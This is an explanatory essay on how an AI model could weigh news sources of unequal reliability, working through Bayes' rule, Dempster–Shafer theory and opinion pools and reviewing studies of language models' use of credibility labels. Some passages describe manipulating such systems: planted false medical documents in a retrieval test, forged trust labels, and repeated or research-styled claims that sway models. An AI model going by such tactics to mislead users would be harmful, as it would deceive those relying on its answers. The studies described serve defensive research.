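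For finished reports, the United States relies more on describing sources than on grading them. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for analysis. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) lists the five main ones as objectivity, political independence, timeliness, use of the available intelligence and good analytic tradecraft. The first tradecraft requirement is to properly describe the quality and credibility of the underlying sources. The companion Directive 206 covers citations and requires analysts to explain what might make a source stronger or weaker.

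A description of a source can include reasons that a letter grade cannot. If a source is described as "a clerk with access to the sailing schedule, who has not seen the ship", an analyst knows what to check next. But descriptions take longer to read, and somebody has to judge whether they are good enough. Van Gelder writes that in the rating process for Directive 203, two raters have to agree on their scores and a third person checks them. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* examines whether the directive is good enough for judging the reasoning in reports. It begins with puzzles that contain all the necessary information, because raters can compare the answers with a known standard.

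### What an assistant could borrow

The most useful idea for an assistant is to judge outlets and claims separately. Users could grade the outlets, and the assistant could judge each claim on the other evidence. A voter who gave Útvarp Saga an E could still get the right referendum date from its website. The assistant would eventually have to combine the two judgments, for example by turning each grade into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

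An assistant with user-set weights would also have to avoid counting the same distrust twice. Schuster, Gautam and Markert found that language models already tend to rank social media accounts below government bodies. If a user tells the assistant to discount social media, it needs a rule for whether that instruction replaces the default weight or adds to it. None of the controls in today's products makes clear which applies.

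A user also needs a way to say "I don't know this outlet". A slider that starts in the middle makes an unfamiliar site look average, and putting "unknown" at the bottom would make it look unreliable. The captains who linked Samet's two scales expected a source with an F to earn "improbable" nearly twice as often as "probably true" (21% against 11%), so they treated a missing record as a bad sign. A separate button, away from the scale, should reduce this confusion. Samet worried instead that F and 6 let graders avoid difficult cases, but a user who skips a difficult rating does little harm if the default weight remains in place.

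Numbers would be clearer than words if the user knows what they count. The question "How many of this outlet's last ten factual reports do you think were right?" has a definite meaning, and someone could check the answer. "Fairly reliable" is vague, and so is a bare weight of 0.75, which might be a probability or a multiplier in a ranking formula. Probabilities are accurate if, for example, about 70% of the reports rated 70% likely to be true turn out to be true. Samet expected even trained officers to struggle with this. Users would probably struggle too, but numbers would at least make their errors visible.

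Users asked "How much do you trust this source?" may report their feelings about the speaker, if they respond to the word "trust" as people did in Kelly and colleagues' study. Asking how often the outlet is right would come closer to measuring source reliability, and asking this separately for each subject would be better still.

In intelligence work, the person who grades a report is often not the analyst who reads it, so the analyst may not know what the grader meant by B. Users who set their own weights would not have this problem when reading their own grades, and Samet's finding that people are fairly steady over time is mildly encouraging. But the language model also has to interpret those grades, and if a user writes that RÚV is "fairly reliable", that could mean 0.40 or 0.80.

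Having someone else do the grading also prevents an analyst who wants a report to be true from raising its grade. Users who set their own weights would lose that protection. A voter who wants Útvarp Saga to be right about the trawlers could raise its weight in seconds, then read the assistant's answer as if it were independent support. An assistant could restore some of the protection by showing what it would have concluded under the default weights.

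Intelligence services have other safeguards that a settings page lacks. Officers have training and supervisors, and they may have to defend a grade that turns out to be wrong. They can also find out whether a ship sailed on the day an informant said it would, while few newspaper readers learn whether last year's stories were accurate. An officer may want an informant to look good, but a colleague can challenge the grade, whereas nobody reviews the settings of a voter who is a longtime listener of a radio station and shares its politics.

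Training may matter less than one would expect. Baker and Mace's flow diagram did not improve officers' grading, and the public read the grades in much the same way as Kelly and colleagues' analysts. Loyalty to an outlet could make a bigger difference, but the participants in those experiments had no reason to feel any because they saw only letters and numbers, without outlets' names.

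## How should reports of unequal reliability be combined?

After a user weights each outlet, the assistant still has to combine their reports into one conclusion. For a yes-or-no claim, it can use a rule from probability theory that is simple enough to work through by hand. The result depends heavily on what the weights measure and on whether the outlets gathered their information independently.

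### Bayes' rule

Suppose the Icelandic voter asks whether the EU has offered in writing to keep foreign trawlers out. Before reading anything, the voter considers yes and no equally likely, so the starting probability, or *prior*, is 0.5. Outlets A and B report that the offer exists, and outlet C reports that it does not. On questions like this, A is right with probability 0.8, B with 0.7 and C with 0.9.

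Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when evidence arrives, and it is simplest to apply using odds. A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, and 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Each report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. An outlet that is right with probability r affirms a true claim with probability r and a false one with probability 1 − r, so its affirmation has a likelihood ratio of r/(1 − r). Its denial divides the odds by the same number.

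A's report therefore multiplies the odds by 4 and B's by about 2.33, while C's denial divides them by 9. The two fairly good outlets almost exactly offset the very good one, leaving odds of about 1.04 to 1, or a probability of about 0.51.

Now the voter decides that C is biased and lowers its reliability setting to 0.6. C's denial then divides the odds by only 1.5, so the probability rises from about 0.5 to about 0.86.

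Equal steps on such a scale have unequal effects. Moving an outlet from 0.5 to 0.6 raises its likelihood ratio from 1 to 1.5, but moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 raises it from 49 to 99. Few people could say whether a newspaper is right 98% or 99% of the time, yet choosing the higher figure roughly doubles the weight of each of its reports as evidence.

The result also depends on the prior, or starting probability. If the voter had thought the offer only 10% likely, the original three reports would have left it at about 10%. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) shows that no number of reports can change a prior of exactly 0 or 1. An assistant therefore needs a prior as well as source weights, and a settings page for sources leaves the choice of prior to the model.

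Giving each outlet a single reliability score also treats it as equally good at recognising true and false claims, so its affirmations and denials count as equally strong evidence. The more general formula that Haenni and Hartmann discuss gives each source two numbers, the chance that it affirms a true claim and the chance that it affirms a false one. Suppose a radio station that opposes EU membership would report a damaging story about the EU 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Its report multiplies the odds that the story is true by only 1.5, but a denial divides them by 4, because the station rarely denies a story that suits it.

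An outlet's track record can also mislead if its claims were easy to get right. A website that announces every morning that the ferries will run on time may be right on 98% of days without checking anything. Its likelihood ratio is 1, because it would make the same announcement on days when they run late. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on Bayesian methods in intelligence work, describes how an adversary could build up a good average with many true but trivial reports, then exploit it with one damaging lie. To estimate r for the voter's question, one would want the outlet's record on claims that were about as uncertain beforehand.

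### Sources that copy each other

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the sources are independent once we know whether the offer exists, so that knowing A's report would not help us predict B's. News outlets often aren't independent in this way because they rewrite each other's stories or rely on the same agency.

If B just copied A, B would have said yes whenever A did, so its report adds no evidence. The original weights then give odds of 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31. The voter's answer has gone from a toss-up to a fairly likely no, although no outlet's weight has changed. Setting B's weight to zero would have had the same effect, so an assistant that misjudges how sources depend on each other can undo careful work on the weights.

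Even a suspicion that B copied A removes most of the support B's report would otherwise add. If B is equally likely to have copied A or reported independently, the probability is about 0.37, much closer to the figure for certain copying than to the 0.51 for independent reports. The error from counting copies as independent reports grows quickly with more outlets. If ten outlets with A's reliability print the same agency story and the assistant counts them separately, it would get odds of about a million to one, when the correct odds are 4 to 1.

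Sources can also share a mistake without copying each other. In *Probability judgement*, Shafer (2016) imagines two neighbours who both say they heard a burglar in his house. Each is a good witness, but a dog could have fooled them both. Shafer treats whether a dog made the noise as a separate question, with its own evidence, and then combines that evidence with the evidence about each witness. If there were a 10% chance that a dog had made the noise, the support for a burglar could not exceed 90%, no matter how many neighbours had heard it. Similarly, a forged leaked document could mislead every news outlet that has seen it.

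An assistant that can't trace where a story came from could use the "cautious" rule described in Pichon (2019), *Information correction and fusion using belief functions*. When two sources say the same thing, the rule amounts to counting only the more reliable one. For A and B, it would ignore B and give 0.31 again. The rule keeps a copied report from counting twice, but it also discards real corroboration, so three independent eyewitnesses would count as one.

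How much weight to give agreement between unreliable reports depends partly on their content. *From Unreliable Sources* gives the example of two people who each blurt out a seven-digit number as a guess. If the numbers match, the chance of coincidence is one in ten million, so they almost certainly have a common origin, even though neither person is reliable. Agreement on a yes-or-no question is far weaker evidence. Eight independent guessers would all have to give the same answer to bring the chance of coincidence below 1%.

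However, reports can also agree because they share a source other than the truth. The two people might both have remembered a taxi company's number, and two newspapers might have taken the same odd detail from one press release. The essay therefore recommends working out how the information travelled before asking which hypothesis it supports. It argues that if intelligence agencies had traced the testimony about Iraq's weapons programme, they would probably have found that it came from political organisations in the West, not from events in Iraq.

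### What "distrust" can mean

Suppose the voter wants the assistant to stop believing C. If the voter sets C's r to 0.5, the assistant ignores C, because it treats C's reports as equally likely to be right or wrong. A and B alone then give a probability of about 0.90. But if the voter lowers r to 0.3, the probability rises to about 0.96. The assistant now treats C as wrong 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, so C's denial counts as evidence for the claim.

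Pichon, Mercier and colleagues (2015), in *Proposition and learning of some belief function contextual correction mechanisms*, call these two corrections discounting and negating. As trust falls, discounting moves the conclusion towards "don't know", and negating moves it towards the opposite of the report. Negating can be appropriate even when the source is honest. In one of their examples, a witness, Jane, says that a murderer had a beard. She does not know that, since she last saw the four suspects, the two with beards have shaved and the other two have grown beards. Anyone who knows this should conclude that the murderer is one of the two men who are now clean-shaven.

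Negating an outlet's reports makes sense only when the outlet is wrong in a consistent direction. Most poor outlets probably aren't, because they repeat rumours, some of which are true. A voter who drags a slider labelled "trust" to the bottom probably wants the assistant to ignore the outlet. If the software sets r = 0 there, it will instead treat every denial from that outlet as proof of the claim being denied.

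The neutral point also depends on the question. It is 0.5 for a yes-or-no claim, but 0.1 when a vote could fall on any of ten equally likely dates. An outlet that names the right date 30% of the time is therefore helpful, because its report triples the probability of the date it names. With the same setting of 0.3, the outlet's yes on a yes-or-no claim would count as evidence for no.

Reliability may also vary within a subject. Pichon and colleagues give the example of a mercury thermometer, which works only between about −38°C and 356°C. Similarly, a news outlet could report accurately on fisheries except when a story concerns its owner.

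### Dempster–Shafer theory

In the original example, the voter ended with a probability of about 0.51 after three informative reports, while someone who had read nothing would be at 0.50. Bayes' rule gives them nearly the same probability, although the voter has strong evidence on both sides and the other person has none. Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statistician Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book, distinguishes the two situations.

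The theory divides a total of 1, called *mass*, among sets of possible answers. Mass on "yes" supports yes, while mass on "yes or no" means "don't know" and supports neither. The *belief* in an answer is all the mass that supports it specifically. Its *plausibility* is all the mass compatible with it, including the "don't know" mass.

In Shafer's example, he gives Betty a 0.9 probability of being reliable, and she tells him that a limb has fallen on his car. If she is reliable, this must be true. If she is unreliable, it may still be true, but her word gives no reason to think so. Her testimony therefore puts 0.9 on "a limb fell", zero on "no limb fell" and 0.1 on "don't know". A Bayesian who gave the claim a probability of 0.9 would have to put the remaining 0.1 on its denial.

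Dempster's combination rule works in four steps:

1. Pair each set that has mass from one source with each set that has mass from the other.
2. Multiply the two masses in each pair.
3. Assign the product to whatever answers the two sets have in common, and discard it if they have none.
4. Scale up what remains so that it adds to 1 again.

If Betty and Sally each have a 0.9 chance of being reliable and both say that a limb fell, the rule gives a belief of 0.99 that it did, because there is only a 0.01 chance that both are unreliable. If Sally instead says that no limb fell, they cannot both be reliable, so the rule discards the 0.81 probability that they are. That leaves 0.09 that only Betty is reliable, 0.09 that only Sally is, and 0.01 that neither is. Dividing each by their total, 0.19, gives 9/19, 9/19 and 1/19.

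Shafer's method of *discounting* handles a source whose report is itself uncertain. It multiplies each mass the source assigns by the probability that the source is reliable and moves the rest to "don't know". In an example from Pichon, a sensor assigns a mass of 0.8 to an aircraft being an airplane or a glider and 0.2 to its being a helicopter, and the sensor has a 0.7 chance of being reliable. After discounting, the masses are 0.56 and 0.14, with 0.30 on "don't know".

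### Zadeh's two doctors

In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who invented fuzzy logic, gave an example that is still a problem for the theory. Two doctors examine a patient. In the version that *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) uses, one assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Each gives zero to the other's main diagnosis. The table shows the products of their masses.

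| | Doctor 2: concussion (0.99) | Doctor 2: tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor 1: meningitis (0.99)** | 0.9801, contradictory | 0.0099, contradictory |
| **Doctor 1: tumour (0.01)** | 0.0099, contradictory | 0.0001, tumour |

The rule discards the three contradictory products and scales the remaining 0.0001 up to 1. The result is complete certainty that the patient has a brain tumour, which both doctors considered very unlikely.

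*Zadeh Example*, a guide to software for such calculations, cites Haenni's reply that the problem lies in how Zadeh modelled the situation, not in the rule. This seems right. The first doctor rules out concussion by giving it a zero, and the second rules out meningitis in the same way. If both are entitled to be that certain, a tumour is the only possibility left. Bayes' rule, given the same zeros as likelihoods, would also make the tumour certain.

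Real doctors make mistakes, so we can treat each one as 0.9 reliable. The first doctor's masses become 0.891 for meningitis, 0.009 for a tumour and 0.1 for "don't know", and the second doctor's change in the same way. Meningitis now remains possible if the second doctor is unreliable, and concussion remains possible if the first is. The combined result is about 0.47 each for meningitis and concussion, 0.01 for a tumour and 0.05 for "don't know". Even a reliability of 0.99 for each doctor would bring the tumour down to about 0.015, so the alarming result occurs only when there is less than 1% doubt about either doctor.

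Other researchers prefer to change the rule. *An Introduction to the DSm Theory*, which presents a rival approach, dismisses discounting as "ad-hoc". It compares alternatives including Yager's rule, which gives the contradictory mass to "don't know" instead of discarding it. For the two doctors, that would leave 0.9999 on "don't know", which is safe but ignores that both doctors thought a tumour unlikely. *Zadeh Example* gets a result that matches a "disjunctive" rule, which assumes only that at least one doctor is right and puts 0.98 on "meningitis or concussion" without choosing between them. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* would switch to possibility theory, which grades how possible each answer is without dividing a fixed total among them.

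Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, argue that some evidence should not be combined at all. Two sources pass their test if one set of cases could have produced both sources' figures without any contradiction within a case. The two doctors' reports fail, even after discounting to 0.9, and so do Betty's and Sally's when they disagree. An assistant that applied the test strictly would refuse to answer many of the questions users most want help with.

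The charge that discounting is ad hoc is not very convincing, because Pichon derives it from the simple assumption that a report is valid if its source is reliable, and otherwise provides no information. Discounting is arbitrary only if someone picks the discount rate after seeing an awkward result. But the critics have a point about the discarded mass. Haenni and Hartmann suggest treating it as a measure of conflict between sources, which an assistant could show. For the undiscounted doctors it is 0.9999, a clear sign that something is wrong with the inputs.

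In the Bayesian example, reliability (r) was the chance that a report is right, but in discounting it is the chance that the source is informative. Pichon's example is a broken watch, which is unreliable in this second sense even when it happens to show the correct time. If an uninformative source is equally likely to say yes or no, a source that is informative with probability 0.8 is right with probability 0.9, because half of its uninformative reports are right by luck.

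Confusing the two meanings changes the answer. If the assistant treated the voter's original weights (0.8, 0.7 and 0.9) as chances of being informative and applied Dempster's rule, it would put about 0.61 on yes, 0.35 on no and 0.04 on "don't know". The voter would see moderate support for the claim instead of a toss-up, even though the settings were the same.

The same confusion can arise with hearsay. *From Unreliable Sources* multiplies the reliabilities along a chain, so information that a 0.5 source passes to a 0.9 source has a reliability of 0.45. That works because the essay defines reliability as the share of information a source preserves. If 0.5 meant the chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the first source would be guessing, and the report would still have a 0.5 chance of being right after any number of retellings.

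For many practical questions, choosing the inputs carefully may matter more than choosing between the theories. Shafer used both theories to judge which part of his house was built first, from five items of evidence that included the footings, some stubs of wood in the attic and a neighbour's opinion. Both gave 0.98 for the concrete section. A single example that Shafer chose himself can't settle the matter, and Zadeh's example of the doctors shows that some inputs can make a theory fail. Dempster–Shafer theory has a clearer advantage for showing results to users, because an assistant could tell the voter how much of its uncertainty comes from missing evidence.

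### Averaging opinions

A simpler approach is to average. A *linear opinion pool* takes a weighted average of the sources' probabilities for the claim. A *logarithmic opinion pool* raises each source's odds to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. In both, the weights usually add up to 1.

If A, B and C give the claim probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, an equally weighted linear pool gives 0.53 and an equally weighted logarithmic pool gives 0.50, both close to the Bayesian result. Without C, both pools give about 0.75, while Bayes' rule gives 0.90. A pool with weights that add to 1 can never produce a probability more extreme than the most extreme one it combines. This limit is sensible if A and B have read the same documents, but too strict if each found separate evidence. If every source has a weight of 1 and the prior is 0.5, the logarithmic pool is the same as Bayes' rule.

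For Zadeh's doctors, the linear pool gives 0.495 to each main diagnosis and 0.01 to a tumour. The logarithmic pool makes the tumour certain, because a zero for a diagnosis from any source with a positive weight rules out that diagnosis.

Pichon shows that, when derived from a model of reliability, the weighted average is the correct rule if exactly one source is reliable and each weight is the chance that its source is the reliable one. News reports rarely meet this condition, since several may be reliable, or none. But averaging is easy to explain, and it prevents a single extreme source from dominating the result.

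### When the reliability is uncertain

So far, every outlet has had a fixed reliability number, but in practice a user is unsure how reliable an outlet is, and its reports are evidence about that. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) gives the example of Anna, who sees an acquaintance claim online that vaccines cause autism. Anna should consider the acquaintance somewhat less reliable and, if she had considered the acquaintance very reliable, should also become a little less sure that vaccines don't cause autism.

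The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a simple model of this two-way revision. A source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, whose reports have nothing to do with the truth. Let h be the prior probability of the claim, s the prior probability that the source is reliable, and a the chance that a randomiser affirms the claim. After the source affirms it, the new probabilities are:

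- for the claim, h(s + (1 − s)a) / (hs + (1 − s)a);
- for the source being reliable, hs / (hs + (1 − s)a).

Trust in the source rises if h, the probability we already gave its claim, is greater than a, the probability that a source answering at random would affirm it. Trust falls if h is smaller than a.

The table shows what happens to a claim with a prior of 0.1 as independent sources affirm it one after another. Each source starts with a 0.5 chance of being reliable, and a is 0.5.

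| Sources that have affirmed the claim | Probability of the claim | Probability that the first source is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The first outlet to report a surprising story loses most of its credibility, then regains it as others confirm the story. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their view of a source after an unlikely report, and their results support the model. An assistant that adjusted weights after each report would need to restore the first outlet's weight as confirmations arrived, or it would penalise outlets for reporting early.

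*From Unreliable Sources* rejects this kind of revision as a fallacy, arguing that one source's reliability does not depend on another's. It warns that adversaries exploit the fallacy by creating many sources that repeat the same falsehood and so appear to vouch for each other. The general objection fails because two things that are independent beforehand can become linked once we learn something about both. Betty's and Sally's reliabilities were independent until their reports contradicted each other. But the practical warning is sound, because the model assumes that unreliable sources answer randomly and independently, while a network of fake accounts is designed to give the same answer.

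The model also leaves out sources such as newspapers, which are neither perfectly reliable nor fully random. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that Bovens and Hartmann's results cover only instruments at these two extremes. Merdes and colleagues compare that model with one by the philosopher Erik Olsson, which allows every degree of reliability from always right to always wrong. Olsson's model is more realistic, but in it a user's prior can determine whether a report counts for or against a claim. Someone with no view of a source might consider every degree of reliability equally likely. If they hear it make one claim they think is only 10% likely, Olsson's model implies that they should expect its next report to be right with probability 0.37. They would then treat that report as evidence against whatever it says.

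Merdes and colleagues conclude from simulations that neither model solves the "bootstrapping" problem. People judge sources by what they already believe, and they get many of their beliefs from sources. Trusting an outlet because it agrees with you is therefore dangerous.

One way to estimate a source's reliability is to test it on claims whose truth is known from elsewhere. Bovens and Hartmann examine this strategy, called calibration, among others for scientific instruments in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. In their model, the probability that a source is reliable rises from 0.5 to 0.67 after it affirms one claim known to be true, and to 0.80 after a second, whatever the user believes about the disputed question. A voter has few such claims available, but a developer or rating body could test sources on large collections of them.

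### What a weight has to specify

A weight has no meaning until the designers decide what it changes in the calculation. Suppose the voter asks the assistant to give C "half weight". The table shows four reasonable readings of that instruction for the original example.

| What "half weight" does to C | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| Gives C half as large a share as A or B in a linear pool | 0.62 |
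| Takes the square root of C's likelihood ratio | 0.76 |
| Treats C as a coin toss half of the time | 0.80 |
| Halves C's chance of being right, from 0.9 to 0.45 | 0.92 |

The last reading makes C slightly worse than a coin toss, so its denial of a claim weakly supports that claim. Treating C as a coin toss half the time probably comes closest to what people mean by half trusting someone. It also means that giving an outlet zero weight ignores it, so users can't accidentally make its reports count as evidence for the opposite. If a product allows users to do that deliberately, it should be a separate option with its own warning.

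Verbal grades have the same problem, since the army captains in Samet's experiment disagreed widely about the probability behind each grade. If one system set "fairly reliable" to 0.8 and another set it to 0.6, a report with that grade would multiply the odds on a yes-or-no claim by 4 in the first system and by only 1.5 in the second. A product also cannot use a ranking system's weights as probabilities. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave AI-generated text a weight of 0.30, which moves a page down a list. If 0.30 were treated as the page's chance of being right, a yes-or-no claim would become less likely when the page asserted it.

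Designers also have to decide which questions a weight covers and whether it can change. If the assistant revises weights as reports come in, users need to see the revised number, or they will believe their original setting still applies. If the assistant doesn't revise the weights, an outlet's weight will stay the same even when the outlet changes its owner or staff.

Finally, the assistant needs a rule for copied reports. Suppose C's denial came from a press release that four other outlets also reprinted. A voter who lowers C's weight would see little change if the assistant still counted the four reprints as separate reports. For the setting to work as intended, the assistant would have to count all five articles as one report and tell the voter that the weight to adjust is that of whoever issued the press release.

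## Does a language model follow the weights it is given?

Once designers have decided what a weight means, they can implement it by filtering sources out, reranking them, labeling them in the prompt, training the model to use such labels, or changing how much attention the model gives each page. Ordinary software can filter and rerank exactly as specified, but that only determines which pages the model reads. The other methods are meant to change how much the model relies on a page's claims, and they work much less dependably.

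### Filtering and reranking

A filter keeps blocked sources from reaching the model, but it may leave the assistant with too little material. Einarsson and colleagues write that a service can trust a curated collection but can't answer every question from it, while the open web covers almost everything at uneven quality. If the Icelandic voter blocks every outlet that has written about trawlers, the assistant must say that it found nothing or answer from its training. Users also can't use a filter to give a source partial weight.

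Reranking allows degrees. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon use the formula

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s),

where sim(q, d) is how closely document d matches query q, and λ(s) is the weight for its source type s. Their system fetches 15 documents and keeps the five with the highest scores. With their weights, an AI-generated page must match the question more than three times as closely as a journal article to outrank it.

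The test used 120 health documents and ten questions about topics such as vaccine safety. Ten of the documents were written for the test to match the questions closely while making false or misleading medical claims. Reranking raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 0.48 to 0.72. But a document counted as relevant if it was on topic, whatever its source, so the gain shows only that documents from better sources in this collection also tended to be on topic.

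The planted documents are a more direct test, and the weights reduced their number only slightly, from 16 of the 50 available places to 14. The number fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. It may have risen because the weights also pushed out harmless blogs, which left room for a planted document. Even the small overall gain depended on the system identifying bad documents by source type, since every planted document was labeled "AI-generated" or "user-generated". One passed off as a government report would have received a weight of 0.90. The test also covered only retrieval, so it can't show whether the weights would have changed an answer.

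*Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds a document's trust and match scores instead of multiplying them. The document's overall score is α times its trust score plus (1 − α) times its match score, with α between 0 and 1. Suppose a trusted page has a trust score of 0.95 and a match score of 0.2, and a distrusted page has 0.3 and 0.8. With α = 0.5, the trusted page ranks first if the scores are added (0.575 to 0.55) but second if they are multiplied (0.19 to 0.24). The same user settings could therefore produce different reading lists in two products.

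Under either formula, the weight affects only whether the model sees a page. The model reads the fifth-ranked page in full and never sees the sixth, so a user could lower an outlet's weight several times with no effect and then lose the outlet completely. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation* partly makes up for this by printing each document's trust score in the prompt and telling the model to rely more on documents with higher scores.

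### Labels in the prompt

A credibility label can be a number, a word such as "low", or a description of the outlet. The model has to take the labels into account as it writes, because no separate program combines them with the evidence.

Models respond to credibility labels in the right direction. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) kept a claim and its source the same and changed only the percentage of earlier questions the source had supposedly got right. Models followed the source more often as that percentage rose.

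Language models can adjust far too little to a source's stated accuracy. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave two small models four-option multiple-choice questions, along with a predictor's answer and its stated accuracy. By Bayes' rule, raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds of the predictor's answer by about 360. The odds rose about 4.3-fold for Qwen 3.5 2B and 1.5-fold for Gemma 4 E2B. Both models still moved towards the answer when the stated accuracy was 25%, the same as chance, and even when it was zero. When the prompt attributed the answer to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model, the odds still rose by about half. These models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether large ones behave the same way.

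In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested how fact-checking models respond to trust labels. Each model read a claim and some evidence marked as high or low trust, then gave a verdict, a confidence level and a decision on whether to search further. The researchers swapped the high and low labels without changing the text. Confidence and searching each moved in the desired direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. The swap also changed 4–23% of confident verdicts from Qwen3 models, and up to 50% from a model that other researchers had trained for fact-checking.

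Su and colleagues count every changed verdict as a fault, because labels can be wrong or forged. But someone who sets an evidential weight wants it to be able to change the conclusion, so it is reasonable for a verdict to move from "supported" to "not enough information" when the sources become less credible. Most of the changes were of this kind. In the main test, though, 13–40% of the changes were reversals between "supported" and "refuted". For one model, about three-quarters of the reversals happened when the swap lowered the credibility of every trusted source at once, which gives no reason to believe the opposite.

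Written descriptions of outlets can help too. Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, collected 6,709 reports on outlets' ownership, funding, biases and failed fact-checks. Human evaluators found that models answered controversial questions better when given these reports. Models at the time were poor at writing such reports. Even with Google search, GPT-3.5 recovered only 26% of the facts in the human-written versions.

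Leaving the model to judge its sources may do little to improve its answers. *ConflictScore* (2026) describes a preliminary test in which a model judged how trustworthy its documents were before revising its answers. Its score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

### Training and attention

*Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) introduced credibility-aware generation, which trains a model to use credibility labels. The researchers took existing question-and-answer datasets, labeled the retrieved documents for credibility, and had a language model write explanations that used the labels to reach the known answer. A second model could then learn from these examples. Their benchmark included questions whose answers change over time and questions with planted misinformation. However, their "credibility" labels covered relevance and timeliness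 as well as the source's authority, whereas a voter who marks down Útvarp Saga is judging only its authority.

Training can also unintentionally change how a model uses labels. Su and colleagues rewarded a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters for correct verdicts, but not for heeding the labels. Afterwards, swapping the labels changed 15.0% of its confident verdicts, up from 10.5%. The whole increase came from switches to or from "not enough information", while reversals became rarer. To stop the labels from affecting verdicts, the researchers then trained models on each claim twice, with the labels swapped but the same correct verdict. This reduced the changes in four of six settings for a smaller model and had no detectable effect on the larger one. A product with evidential weights would need training with nearly the opposite aim.

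The last method changes the model's internal calculations. *Attention* is the step that determines how strongly each earlier word affects the next one, and a model has many "attention heads" that do this in parallel. *CrAM* (2024) finds the most influential heads and scales down their attention to documents with low credibility scores, without retraining the model.

*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the attention on each document by its credibility score, then rescales so that total attention stays the same. A second version, for models whose internals can't be accessed, puts the scores in the prompt as words. It asks the model several times, using different estimates of the scores, and keeps the most typical answer. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of questions answered correctly.

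| Model and question set | No scores | Scores in the prompt | Scores applied to attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 43.0 | 50.0 | 48.4 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 74.1 | 75.9 | 74.6 |
| Gemma 7B, HotpotQA | 26.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Gemma 7B, TriviaQA | 58.8 | 79.2 | 57.9 |

Both versions usually helped, but each made Gemma worse on one of these question sets. Some of the prompt version's benefit may come from asking the model several times.

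CrEst gives a document a high score if its content is close to that of the other documents, whatever the outlet's record. The method can therefore favour the wrong side when more than half of the documents are unreliable. A developer could replace these scores with a user's weights, but halving the attention on a page doesn't necessarily halve how much it counts as evidence. A business that rents a closed model usually couldn't use this method, because it has no access to the attention step.

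### Popularity, style and repetition

A user's weight is also only one of the things that sway a model. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 13 models. Each model answered questions with numerical answers, was told that a named news site gave a different figure, and answered again. The size of the change in its answer had a correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Newer and larger models were better at resisting false figures but no better at telling good sources from bad. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so later models may do better.

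The researchers also had the models rate each site before answering again. These ratings correlated at 0.41 with published reliability scores, and the changes in the models' answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings. The models misjudged sources and didn't fully act on their own judgments. A user who supplies the weights can correct the misjudgments but can't make the models fully act on those weights.

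The style of a source's claim can influence a model more than its substance. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure. A source that only asserted its figure had little influence, while one that described a plausible method had a lot. Adding valid statistics increased that influence, and adding impossible ones increased it about 74% as much. One of the impossible statistics was a margin of error far too narrow for the sample. All six models nearly always caught this error when they saw the claim alone. An outlet that a user had given a low weight might therefore regain influence just by sounding like a research report, although Pradhan and Goley didn't test this.

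Repetition has a similar effect. When Schuster and colleagues gave models conflicting tables from a social media user and a government, showing the user's table twice shifted the models towards it by an average of 30 percentage points. Showing it once with two users' names above it shifted them by only 6 points, so the repeated text mattered more than the number of people behind it. Telling the models that repetition should not influence them was usually not enough to prevent this. Fine-tuning one small model and adding a prompt about credibility cut the effect by almost 80% and kept most of the model's original preferences.

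Stronger models handle repeated claims better. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested whether models accept lies about invented people when several outlets report them. Phi4 and Llama 3.2, which are small enough to run locally, ignored a note that all the reports were reprints of one agency story, but Gemini 2.5 Pro took it into account. Without the note, Gemini accepted 76% of the lies after three identical reports and 100% after three differently worded ones. A newspaper that rewrites an agency story may therefore influence a model more than one that reprints it.

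### What a retrieval weight cannot reach

Weights on retrieved pages don't affect what a model learned in training. If Útvarp Saga's articles were in the training data, blocking the station removes its links, but the model could still repeat its claims from memory, with no source shown for the voter to object to.

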